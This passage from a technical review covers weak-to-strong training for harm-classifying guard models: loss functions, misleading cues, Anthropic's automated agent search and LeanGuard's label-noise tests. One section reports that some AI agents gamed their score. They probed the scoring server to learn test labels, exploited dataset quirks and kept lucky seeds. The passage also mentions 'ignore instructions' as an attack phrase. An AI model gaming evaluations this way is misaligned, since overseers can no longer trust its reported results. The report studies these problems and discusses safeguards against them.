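Suppose the teacher used no penalty, so its weights are the true ones plus some noise it picked up in training. The true weights have an average square of 1 and the noise has an average square of 0.25, which makes the teacher's error 0.25. If the features are independent and equally scaled, and weak labels are unlimited, a penalty on the student shrinks all the weights by the same factor. With a factor of 0.8, the student's error is

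0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.20

The student's training adds the regularisation that the teacher's training should have included. With a shrinkage factor below 0.6, the student would do worse than the teacher, because the shrinkage would remove too much of the true signal.

Moniri and Hassani prove that a penalty on the student can help in this way only if the teacher's penalty was below its best value. In that case, if the student has more weak labels than features, any student penalty up to some limit works. If it has fewer, the penalty has to fall within a certain range, and sometimes no value works.

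Even where the method works, it may not improve a classifier. Multiplying every weight by 0.8 brings all the outputs closer to zero without changing their signs, so the student in the example would give the same verdicts as its teacher.

Pretraining allows a more useful kind of regularisation. If the student has already learned a direction close to the true one, the penalty is light on that direction and heavy on the rest. Moniri and Hassani show that such a student can outperform even a teacher trained with the best possible penalty. In their simulations, this required a close match between the learned and true directions, and students with a poor match never outperformed the teacher at any penalty. They also analysed a two-layer network, in which a student can learn an easy, task-specific feature from the teacher while keeping a harder feature from pretraining that the teacher never learned.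 Too much training on the teacher's labels can erase the harder feature.

### Early correction, then harm from overtraining

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows a student through training in more detail. Each example contains an easy cue, a hard cue or both, along with noise. The teacher is a linear network that can use only easy cues, so it guesses at random when an example has only a hard one. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both kinds.

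The student learns the hard cues from examples that also contain easy ones, because the teacher labels those examples correctly. In harm detection, these examples might combine an obvious threat with trading jargon. The student can then recognise the jargon in requests without a threat. This can't happen if jargon never appears alongside anything the teacher recognises. A real teacher might also label every jargon-only request harmless, which would be harder to correct than random guesses.

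In a simulation with an 85.1% accurate teacher, the outcome depended on how many weak labels the student was trained on. With 75, the student fitted all of them and ended up about as accurate as the teacher. With 2,000, it was still more accurate than the teacher at the end of training. With 20,000, its accuracy on new examples quickly became almost perfect, then declined as training continued. In this last case, the student's predictions at first matched the correct labels and differed from the wrong ones. Oh and colleagues prove that this early correction occurs when data is plentiful. They observed the later decline in experiments but did not prove it.

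Oh and colleagues suggest that the decline happens because, once the student fits the correct labels, they contribute very little gradient, while each wrong label still contributes almost its full gradient. The wrong labels then dominate training, and the student begins to unlearn the hard cues. The confidence loss and generalised cross-entropy both reduce the gradient from labels that the student confidently rejects, so they should delay the decline, but Oh and colleagues did not test either.

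An experiment on altered images of handwritten digits showed a similar but less clear pattern. Compared with its teacher, the student was 1.4 points less accurate with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Results varied by more than a point between runs, and each size had only five runs. If the pattern is real, a developer who adds millions of weak labels and trains until the student fits them could get a worse guard model than one who used fewer.

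### When the student is confidently wrong

All these methods rely partly on the student's judgement, which can be wrong. Suppose a harmful request uses trading jargon that the student doesn't understand, so it gives the request only a 0.01 probability of harm. The teacher has seen similar cases and correctly gives it 0.8. The table shows how strongly each loss pulls the student's raw score towards the teacher, and where the student would end up if it trained on this request indefinitely. For the confidence loss, we assume that α has reached its maximum and that predictions are rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold of one half. For generalised cross-entropy, we round the teacher's label to 1.

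| Loss | Assumption about the student | Pull | Final probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Label smoothing, *s* = 0.2 | None | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | Its verdicts are mostly right after the warm-up | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | The same | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Confidence window | Its confident predictions are right | 0 | 0.01 |
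| Generalised cross-entropy, *k* = 0.7 | It is usually right when it strongly rejects a label | 0.04 | 1 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | The same, and the teacher favours the right answer even when unsure | 0.01 | 1 |

The figures would be the same if the request were harmless and the teacher wrong. A loss that helps the student keep its correct answers when the teacher's label is wrong therefore helps it keep its mistakes, to the same degree, when the label is right.

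However, the methods fail in different ways. Generalised and reverse cross-entropy only slow the correction. The correction strengthens as the student becomes less certain, so enough training would fix the mistake, though one or two passes through the data may not. With the confidence loss, the mistake remains unless the student learns better from other requests, because the loss's target stays below one half however long training lasts.

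Other methods depend on the student's prior knowledge less directly. Early stopping relies on the student learning the truth before the teacher's errors. If its pretraining favours the wrong answer, stopping early preserves that answer. Relabelling relies on the trained student making fewer mistakes than its teacher. If it doesn't, relabelling passes the student's mistakes on to the next copy. Filtering with a probe relies on examples with similar activations having similar true labels, so it may discard the few correct labels on a kind of harm that the student confuses with something innocent.

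A developer can use a modest number of correct labels to check whether the confidence loss is likely to help. After the warm-up period, the developer would collect examples on which the student confidently contradicts the teacher and have people judge which model is right. If the student is usually right, a high α is reasonable. If the teacher is usually right, even in only one category of harm, the confidence loss will tend to preserve the student's mistakes in that category, and plain cross-entropy is safer there.

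## Teachers that rely on misleading cues

Structured errors often begin in the teacher's training data. If some feature of the text usually accompanies harm there, the teacher may learn to rely on that feature even though it doesn't make a message harmful. This is a spurious correlation, which can hold almost perfectly in one collection of text and fail in another.

### Slurs as a misleading cue

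Suppose, as an illustration, that a teacher learns from forum posts in which slurs and harm nearly always go together. The posts fall into four types:

| | With a slur | Without a slur |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Open abuse (common) | Polite hate speech (rare) |
| Harmless | Quoted or reclaimed slurs (rare) | Ordinary conversation (common) |

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use about themselves. If the two rare types make up 5% of the posts, a teacher that flags exactly the posts that contain slurs is 95% accurate, but it misjudges every post of the rare types. It misses polite hate speech and flags people who quote a slur to object to it. In a community where these types make up 40% of the posts, the same teacher's accuracy falls to 60%. Its errors follow a rule as simple as the one about long prompts in OpenAI's experiment, so a student could learn them quickly.

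The numbers are invented, but real detectors have made both kinds of error. *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) reports that detectors often mistake reclaimed slurs for hate speech and tend to miss comparisons of people to animals, which can be made without hateful words.

Researchers use "minority group" to mean the examples on which the cue misleads, and "group imbalance" to mean the scarcity of those examples. The minority group's share of the weak teacher's own training data can differ from its share of the data the teacher labels for the student.

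### What happens when the two shares differ

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) used a mathematical model to work out the effect of both shares in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (presented at ICLR 2026). In the model, the correct output depends only on a large set of core features, such as what a post expresses about people. A few group features, such as the kind of community the post comes from, have different averages in the majority and the minority.

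The teacher and student are both linear models on fixed features. Each can use the core features directly, along with products of core and group features. The products let a model weigh the same evidence differently in each group. The true rule is the same in both groups, so the correct weight for every product is zero. The teacher's features mix core and group information heavily, so it must learn to ignore many products. The student's pretraining has separated the two kinds of information better, so it has no more of these products than the teacher.

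Both models could therefore represent the truth exactly. The teacher makes errors only because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels, and more labels would correct them. A teacher that cannot recognise polite hate speech at all has a worse problem, which this theoretical model does not cover.

Let *t* be the minority share in the teacher's training data, *s* the share in the data it labels for the student, and *r* the share in the test data. In the simplest case, the student's group features are unrelated to the teacher's and weak labels are unlimited. The mean squared errors are then

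teacher's error = *c* × [*k* + (*r* − *t*)² × *D*]

student's error = *c* × [1 + (*s* − *t*)² × *D*]

Here *k* is one more than the number of group features the teacher uses, and *D* measures how far apart the two groups are in those features. The factor *c* grows with the noise in the teacher's training labels and shrinks as their number grows. The table gives both errors as multiples of *c*, for *k* = 3, *D* = 50 and a test set with equal shares of both groups:

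| Minority share in teacher's data | Minority share in student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11 | 1 |
| 10% | 30% | 11 | 3 |
| 10% | 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 40% | 40% | 3.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 10% | 3.5 | 5.5 |

When the two shares match, the student always gains, given enough weak labels. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares. In the last row, which uses the shares from Liu and colleagues' example, the student does worse than its teacher even with unlimited weak labels.

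This happens because a fitted linear model is most reliable near the average of its training data. In this simple case, the student learns the teacher's average behaviour on the data the teacher labels. If that data has the same mix as the teacher's training data, the student learns the teacher's behaviour where it is most reliable, and the rest of the teacher's error averages out. With a different mix, the student learns from the teacher where the teacher is less reliable, and more weak labels from that mix only make the student copy this behaviour more exactly.

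A student whose group features resemble the teacher's can copy more of the teacher's errors, so it usually gains less. The best mix of groups in the student's data can also change. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, where the minority made up 10% of the teacher's data, the best minority share for the student rose from 10% to 34% as the student's features represented the group more strongly.

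The outright failure in the last row deserves some caution, because the formulas treat a larger minority share as a shift in the average of the group features and leave out the extra variation that comes from mixing two groups. They give the teacher in that row an error of 11 on the majority alone and 21 on the minority alone, but only 3.5 on an equal mix, which should be their average, 16. With the missing variation included, the student's error still grows with the squared difference. But for a student whose features don't register the group at all, the errors in the last row become about 3.1 for the teacher and 1.3 for the student, so the student wins. The experiments are therefore better evidence than this example that a mismatch does harm.

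### Experiments on four sets of photographs

Liu and colleagues formed ten teacher–student pairs from five pretrained vision models and trained only the final classification layer of each model. They tested on equal numbers of examples from each group. They measured both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the slur example, the worst group might be polite hate speech.

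The researchers ran two comparisons, raising the minority share in the student's data in both. In the first, the teacher learned from balanced data, so the increase moved the student's data closer to the teacher's. In the second, the teacher learned from the original, imbalanced data, so the increase moved the student's data away from the teacher's. The last two columns show how many of the ten pairs changed as the theory predicts.

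| Dataset | What usually coincides | Original minority share | Balanced teacher: gain rose (average / worst group) | Imbalanced teacher: gain fell (average / worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird and background | 5% | 10 / 10 | 7 / 8 |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender of a face | 0.5% | 10 / 9 | 8 / 7 |
| BG-COCO | Cats with indoor scenes, dogs with outdoor ones | 5% | 9 / 10 | 8 / 7 |
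| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% | 7 / not defined | 9 / not defined |

The results for the balanced teacher only weakly support the theory, because more minority examples with good labels should help almost any student. The imbalanced teacher is a better test. With that teacher, balancing the students' training data, a standard remedy for misleading cues, reduced the gain in average accuracy for 32 of the 40 combinations of dataset and pair. The teacher and the test set stayed the same, so the smaller gains mean that these students became less accurate. A plausible explanation is that the teacher labelled the added minority photographs badly.

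### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group an example belongs to. They first train the student on the teacher's labels as usual, then train it again on only the examples where it is most confident, for instance the top 40%, still using the teacher's labels. The second round uses generalised cross-entropy, which gives less weight to labels to which the student assigns very low probability.

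The method raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, setting and model pair. The table shows mean improvements relative to ordinary training, so a rise from 50% to 55% accuracy counts as 10%.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher, imbalanced student data: average / worst group | Imbalanced teacher, balanced student data: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% / 10.1% | 7.7% / 32.2% |
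| BFFHQ | 5.5% / 4.1% | 3.1% / 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% / 11.8% | 4.5% / 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% / not defined | 11.2% / not defined |

With an imbalanced teacher, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, and the teacher had labelled nearly all of them correctly. Selecting them therefore moved the student's data back towards the teacher's mix, as the theory recommends. The selection also mattered more than the loss function in this setting. Removing the selection lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, depending on the dataset, while switching back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by only 0.5 to 1 point.

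The method improved accuracy on the worst group even though it discarded most of the minority photographs. This was possible because the student already had good features from pretraining, and wrong labels on minority photographs hurt it more than having few such photographs.

On Waterbirds, retraining also beat OpenAI's confidence loss in both settings, though only modestly with the imbalanced teacher, where improvement was most needed. In that setting, retraining improved worst-group accuracy by 32%, and the reported difference implies that the confidence loss improved it by almost 29%.

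The comparison with ordinary training probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Liu and colleagues searched up to 14 combinations of subset size and loss setting, and they took any validation set they needed from the balanced test data. To tune the method the same way, a developer would need correct labels and enough minority examples to balance the validation set, and so would have to know what the misleading cue is.

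### From photographs to harmful text

Training data for guard models contains such cues. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) found that two widely used training sets almost always label refusals of harmful prompts as harmless, even though a reply can open with a refusal and then give harmful help. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a similar problem in data for detecting attacks on AI agents, where phrases such as "ignore instructions" are common in attacks but harmless texts with similar wording are scarce. A teacher trained on such data might then have to label live traffic in which security engineers discuss these phrases every day. The traffic may also differ from the training data in topics, languages and styles of attack, and each difference can change how often a cue misleads.

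The theory is more reassuring in one common case, where the developer has the teacher label a random sample of live traffic, trains the student on it, and cares about average error on the same traffic. The student's training data and the test data then have the same mix. By the identity for inherited errors, a linear student that can represent the truth cannot do worse than its teacher on that traffic, whatever data the teacher learned from. The mismatch still raises the error of both models, so the student may be better than its teacher but not good enough to deploy.

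The guarantee no longer holds if the student's training mix differs from the traffic it later classifies. That happens when a developer searches for harmful examples to add, as Google's engineers did, or when attackers change their methods after training. Adding examples of rare harms is still sensible, but the teacher's labels on those examples most need human checking.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on text in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained teachers on one kind of data and had them label another. On photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, students trained on those labels did worse than their teachers in 11 cases. Students did better on text, beating their teachers in all five pairings of language models on product reviews and medical exam questions, with a PGR of 11% to 50%. The confidence loss gave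 a lower PGR than plain training in four of the five pairings.

Jeon and colleagues also used a teacher trained on helpfulness preferences to label harmlessness preferences. The student recovered 22% of the gap, compared with 23% when the teacher had learned from harmlessness data. This suggests that the change of topic did little damage, but the student in the mismatched case had three times as many training examples, which may have hidden some of the damage. The student was also a model that writes replies rather than a classifier, and it was scored by how often GPT-4o preferred its replies.

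These shifts change many things about the data at once, so they can't isolate the effect of one misleading cue. Liu and colleagues did isolate it, but only on images and with frozen features. Neither study varied how often a text cue, such as a slur, is misleading, or trained a harmful-content classifier. A language model may have learned in pretraining that people reclaim slurs, which would make it less likely to learn the teacher's rule. But full fine-tuning gives it more freedom to learn that rule.

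The retraining method would need at least one change before anyone tried it on a guard model. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the student's most confident 40% could be almost all obviously harmless, leaving very few harmful examples to learn from. A developer could instead select the most confident examples separately from those the teacher labelled harmful and those it labelled harmless. Even then, the selection could keep open abuse and drop polite hate speech. It could also keep polite hate speech mislabelled as harmless, if the student had already learned the teacher's rule well enough to be confident in it.

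## Anthropic's automated search for training methods

People devised all the training methods described so far, and each team could test only a few. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, to find ways to raise the PGR of a student trained on a weak teacher's labels. The agents reached a far higher PGR than the researchers had, though none of the tasks was harm detection. Some agents also cheated, and the agents' methods did not always work in other settings.

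### Three tasks and one score

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. Both are small enough that a training run took less than two hours. In the chat preference task, the model judges which of two replies is better. In the maths and coding tasks, it judges whether an answer or a program is correct. Each task had two test sets and separate training data for the teacher and the student.

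| Task | Training data and similar test set | Different test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Maths checking | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME, a school mathematics contest |
| Code checking | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. One trained the student on all the weak labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. A third drew out the student's own answers without labels, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques that helped the teacher judge. Their best PGR on chat preference was 0.23.

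The agents then worked in separate computing environments, from which the researchers had removed all the correct labels. To score a method, an agent sent its predictions for the test items to a server, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this any number of times. They also posted their findings on a shared forum and reused one another's code.

After five more days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR on chat preference was 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score.

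The comparison with people is uneven because the two researchers tuned existing methods for a week, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The researchers' score of 0.23 indicates how well existing methods work on this task, but it doesn't show what two people could do with the agents' time and budget.

Wen and colleagues explain five of the agents' methods, the best of which reached 0.93. Each has its own way of dealing with labels that may be wrong:

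| Method | PGR on chat preference | Treatment of doubtful labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 0.93 | Mostly ignores them, then trains the student to answer consistently |
| EM | 0.78 | Replaces them with estimates of the truth |
| "Overlap density" | 0.75 | Drops them |
| Confident examples first | 0.68 | Postpones them |
| Smoothing by learnability | 0.62 | Moves them towards one half |

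### Estimating where the teacher errs

EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the correct labels. The method has five steps:

1. The untrained student compares the two replies under several prompts and in both orders. Its average preference gives a prior probability that the first reply is better.
2. The method estimates how the teacher's error rates vary from item to item. It uses four features: the teacher's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether student and teacher agree.
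3. Bayes' rule combines the prior, the weak label and the error rates into a new probability for each item.
4. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the weak labels.
5. The method re-estimates the error rates with the help of the trained student's predictions, and computes new probabilities. It goes through steps 4 and 5 twice.

To see how this would work for harm detection, let *p* be the student's prior probability that a prompt is harmful, and let *m* and *a* be the teacher's miss rate and false-positive rate on prompts of this kind. Step 2 looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable. It uses the earlier formula for the probability of a "harmful" label, (1 − *m*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*), with the student's opinion in place of the truth. If the teacher labels the prompt harmless, Bayes' rule gives

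probability of harm = *mp* / [*mp* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)]

Suppose the student gives each of two prompts a 0.7 probability of harm. One is in plain language, which the teacher handles well, and the other is in trading jargon, which the teacher often misses.

| | Plain language | Trading jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's miss rate | 10% | 60% |
| Teacher's false-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of harm if the teacher says "harmless" | 0.20 | 0.60 |
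| Probability of harm if the teacher says "harmful" | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The same "harmless" label changes the student's prediction on the plain prompt but not on the one with jargon. The confidence loss can't treat the two prompts differently, because it gives the student's prediction the same weight on every item.

Step 2 is the difficult one, because error rates that depend on the input can't be worked out from noisy labels alone, as *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) points out. If a teacher labels 40% of jargon requests harmful, it could be right every time, or all of the requests could be harmful and the teacher could be missing 60% of them. Telling these cases apart requires an extra assumption. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that similar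 items have similar error rates. *InstanT* (2023) includes a proof that three informative labels per item are enough to identify the rates, and that fewer are not. Three teachers could supply these labels if their mistakes were unrelated, but large models tend to make the same mistakes.

The agents' method relies on the student's prior instead, so a bad prior can cause errors. Suppose all the jargon requests are harmful, the teacher correctly flags 80% of them, and the student gives each a 0.01 probability of harm. Given this prior, the best explanation of the labels is that the teacher wrongly flags about 80% of harmless jargon requests. The method would then disregard the teacher's correct labels and leave the probability of harm at about 0.01.

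Earlier work had used similar ideas. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) also describes a way to estimate the true label from the noisy label and the text. There, labels from Llama 3 70B had about the same overall error rate as artificially corrupted ones, but their accuracy varied more from class to class, which is a reason to estimate error rates for each class instead of assuming a single one. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) alternated between training a student and using its predictions to decide which of several specialised teachers to trust on each image. They also discarded labels on which teacher and student disagreed too much. On OpenAI's image task, the combination beat training with a single teacher by more than 15%.

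### Dropping, postponing and softening labels

The agents' "overlap density" method keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text inside the model. An example scores well if its nearest neighbours share its weak label and a simple classifier trained on other examples can predict that label. It also scores well if it has many close neighbours and the teacher is fairly but not extremely confident (a probability near 0.89 or 0.11). The method then balances the two classes and trains the student on the remaining examples.

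This filter should remove scattered mistakes, because a wrong label among correctly labelled neighbours scores badly. It would not remove mistakes that come from a blind spot, because the neighbours would share the wrong label and the classifier would predict it easily. EleutherAI's similar but milder filter, which dropped 10% of the examples, did worse than ordinary training. Nobody has established why the agents' version worked better. The agents dropped far more examples, used other signals and worked on a different task.

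The method's name comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), which defines overlap density differently, as the share of examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. In Oh and colleagues' analysis, the student learns hard cues from such examples. To find them, Shin and colleagues first identify examples on which the teacher has low confidence, which probably contain only hard patterns. They then look for examples with embeddings similar to these on which the teacher is confident. The agents' score doesn't measure this similarity. The original version may be more useful for a guard model, since it would select obvious threats that also contain jargon.

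In another of the agents' methods, the student makes two passes through the half of the data on which the teacher is most confident, then three passes through all of it at half the learning rate. The lower rate limits how much the less certain labels can undo what the student has already learned. This order helps if the teacher is more often right when it is confident, but if the teacher is confidently wrong about trading jargon, the student learns that mistake first.

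Smoothing by learnability takes the word "epiplexity" from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), where it means the structure, as opposed to random content, that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The agents' method splits the data in two, trains a copy of the student on each half, and uses each copy to label the half it wasn't trained on. No example therefore gets its new label from a model trained on its old one. The method then trains another copy on the new labels and records how far the loss on each example falls. A large fall is supposed to indicate structure, and a small one noise. The 60% of examples with the largest falls keep their labels. The method moves the other labels towards 0.5, most strongly where the loss fell least.

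Either assumption can fail. The loss also falls very little on an easy example that the student gets right from the start, and the student can learn a teacher's mistakes if they are consistent. That may partly explain why this method scored lowest of the five.

### Looking for consistent answers

The method with a PGR of 0.93 uses the teacher least. It shows the student each pair of replies in both orders and looks for a direction in the student's activations along which the two answers are confident and consistent, meaning that the same reply should be better in both orders. This technique, known as contrast-consistent search, needs no labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better". The method therefore chooses the end that agrees with the teacher on most examples.

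The method then compares the resulting answers with the weak labels. Examples on which they agree appear often in the training data, while those on which they disagree almost disappear. The student makes one pass through this data. After that, the method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves them in the directions that improve a second score, again computed without labels:

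score = consistency × confidence

If *p* is the model's probability that reply A is better when A comes first, and *p*′ is its probability that reply B is better when B comes first, consistency is 1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*′)| and confidence is |2*p* − 1|. The score is their product. A student that gives the first reply 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other has a consistency of 1 and a score of 0.8. A student that gives the first reply 0.9 both times, because it prefers whichever reply comes first, has a consistency of 0.2 and a score of 0.16. The method repeats the procedure with 16 random seeds, drops the most extreme predictions and averages the rest.

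The score penalises a preference for the first reply, but it can't detect a wrong rule that the student applies consistently. A student that always prefers the longer reply could get a perfect score. Only the comparison with the teacher protects against this, and it fails if the teacher also prefers longer replies.

A guard model would pose a further problem because it classifies a single prompt, so there are no two replies to swap. Swapping replies reverses the correct answer, which prevents a student from doing well by always giving the same one. A developer could instead ask whether the prompt is harmful and then whether it is harmless, but a guard that confidently called every prompt harmless would be perfectly consistent. Agreement with the teacher wouldn't expose this failure either. If 1% of prompts are harmful and the teacher has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, such a guard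 agrees with the teacher 97% of the time.

### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on chat preference and applied them to maths and code, allowing changes only to the settings. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the best hand-tuned result for code. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but hurt performance on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much weaker on code than on maths.

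They also tried the EM method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with helpfulness preferences and Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the model's preferences being too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it to choose between A and B with a single token, and they suspect this failed to draw out what the model knew. They think it might have done better if it had reasoned before choosing, but they did not test this.

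The explanation is consistent with the formula above. If the student gives every item a prior of one half, the probability of a "harmful" label is (1 − *m* + *a*)/2. This equals one half both for a teacher that errs 10% of the time in each class and for one that guesses at random. The method then can't estimate the teacher's accuracy from the labels, so it can't correct them.

According to the technical write-up, this trial tested the EM method, which scored 0.78, so it is poor evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's summary instead calls the tested method the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed. The trial is better evidence that a method can depend on something as specific as how clearly a model states its preferences.

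### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised the PGR without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and also identified which model had written each program and which models tended to be right. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. They ran the main search on chat preference because it was the hardest of the three tasks to game.

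Testing on a different kind of data did not expose these shortcuts. In maths and code, methods that exploited quirks of the data also did well on the contest problems and the harder programs, because these shared the quirks. A guard model could likewise pass a new test if the training data and the test both came from sources that nearly always label refusals harmless.

Other agents exploited the scoring server. An agent could learn an item's correct label by changing its prediction for that item and checking whether the PGR rose, and agents did this for the five items they were least sure of. Some trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of this. Limiting submissions stopped these exploits only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic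 detected the cheating on maths and code and disqualified those entries.

### Choosing methods by repeated scoring

Even without deliberate cheating, the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Luck affects PGR more when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is small. Suppose 100 methods are equally good, random variation moves each measured accuracy by about one percentage point, and the gap is ten points. The random variation in PGR is then about 0.1, and the best of the 100 will on average score 0.25 too high. Luck on this scale could easily explain the difference between 0.75 and 0.78, but not a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

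Agents can also adapt to the test data, since each new idea depends on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) described this problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants who keep resubmitting begin to fit the data behind the leaderboard. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on a language model that spent 200 rounds improving a classifier of forest types, with every change scored on the same 2,000 examples. Under the worst of the usual selection rules, 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement, but the final gain was overstated by only about half a point, out of nearly seven. A method found this way may therefore be about as good as it looks and still contain several useless steps.

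How much the agents overfit seems to depend on what they are trying to do. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, including one of human preferences. They then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning approach in at most 32 tokens. The fresh agent largely matched the original result, so the result can't have depended on much information about the validation data. But when the first agents could see the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. This advantage disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce it.

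Wen and colleagues' agents had no direct access to the test labels, but some of them behaved much like the second group. Bertran and colleagues' test would suit the agents' methods well. A developer could have someone rebuild a method from a short description, with new random seeds, and score it once on new data. Any gain that came from a lucky seed or a few improperly obtained test labels would then disappear.

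Another safeguard is to give the agent less feedback. Sun and colleagues' own system tells the agent only whether it has accepted a change, and it accepts one only on strong statistical evidence. It accepted no false improvements in 60 runs, and its final gains were almost as large as the best of the others. Getting one more label right would never be enough evidence for a change to be accepted, so an agent couldn't extract labels one at a time.

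In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as complying with disguised harmful requests. This is closer to safety work, but the models were learning to behave well rather than to classify harm. One benchmark was kept hidden from the agents, and for all ten behaviours the top method beat the untrained model on it. When the agents could optimise only a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same model to try for a better score.

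A deeper problem is that the search used correct labels to decide which methods to keep, even though the student trained only on weak labels. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, examined this practice in earlier research, where the weak labels came from sources such as keyword rules. Every method they tested beat its weak labels when they chose settings with clean validation data, but barely improved on those labels when the validation data was weakly labelled too. Training directly on the clean validation data usually did better still, and ten clean examples per class were enough for most of the text classification tasks.

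Anyone who has the labels needed to compute PGR could train the student on some of them. Wen and colleagues do not report how well that would have worked. Their search makes practical sense only if the method it finds can be reused where correct labels are scarce, so the results on maths, code and Claude Sonnet 4 are more informative than the PGR of 0.97.

Weak labels may be more useful on difficult tasks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that the earlier benchmarks were too easy. On two harder tasks, with 31 and 77 classes, models trained only on clean labels needed more than 1,000 of them to match methods that also used weak labels. Their most relevant task for harm detection was finding unfair clauses in terms of service, where over 90% of the sentences belong to one class. On this task, a model trained first on weak labels and then on 200 clean ones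 still scored about five points higher than a model trained on the clean ones alone. A developer with a few hundred checked examples of harm could run the same comparison before paying for a search.

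## LeanGuard and random label errors

LeanGuard is a guard model released in June 2026. Unlike most of the researchers discussed so far, its developers studied harm detection itself. They flipped a known share of the model's training labels at random and measured how much worse it became. They did not use a weak teacher, so their results apply directly only to random errors.

### The model and its training data

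LeanGuard is an encoder with 395 million parameters, built on the open model ModernBERT-large. It reads the whole text in one pass and gives a probability for each label, without generating any text. Its developers wanted to know whether a guard model gains from writing out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, as GuardReasoner does. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained that model on existing moderation data, to which GPT-4o had added the reasoning that led to each known label. LeanGuard's developers used 127,465 of these examples, with the labels but not the reasoning.

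The model judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether a reply is a refusal. The developers scored it on 13 public benchmarks, averaged the F1 scores within each of these three tasks, and then averaged the three results, so a third of the final score measures refusal detection rather than harm detection.

With the original labels, LeanGuard averaged 82.90 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The smallest GuardReasoner, with about a billion parameters, scored 82.05 and needed about 100 times as much computation per verdict. The two models differ in more than whether they reason, so the developers also trained one Llama model both ways. It scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

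### The effect of random flips

For the noise experiment, the developers also trained a smaller model, T5, which has 220 million parameters and writes its label as text.

| Labels flipped at random | LeanGuard's F1 | T5's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |
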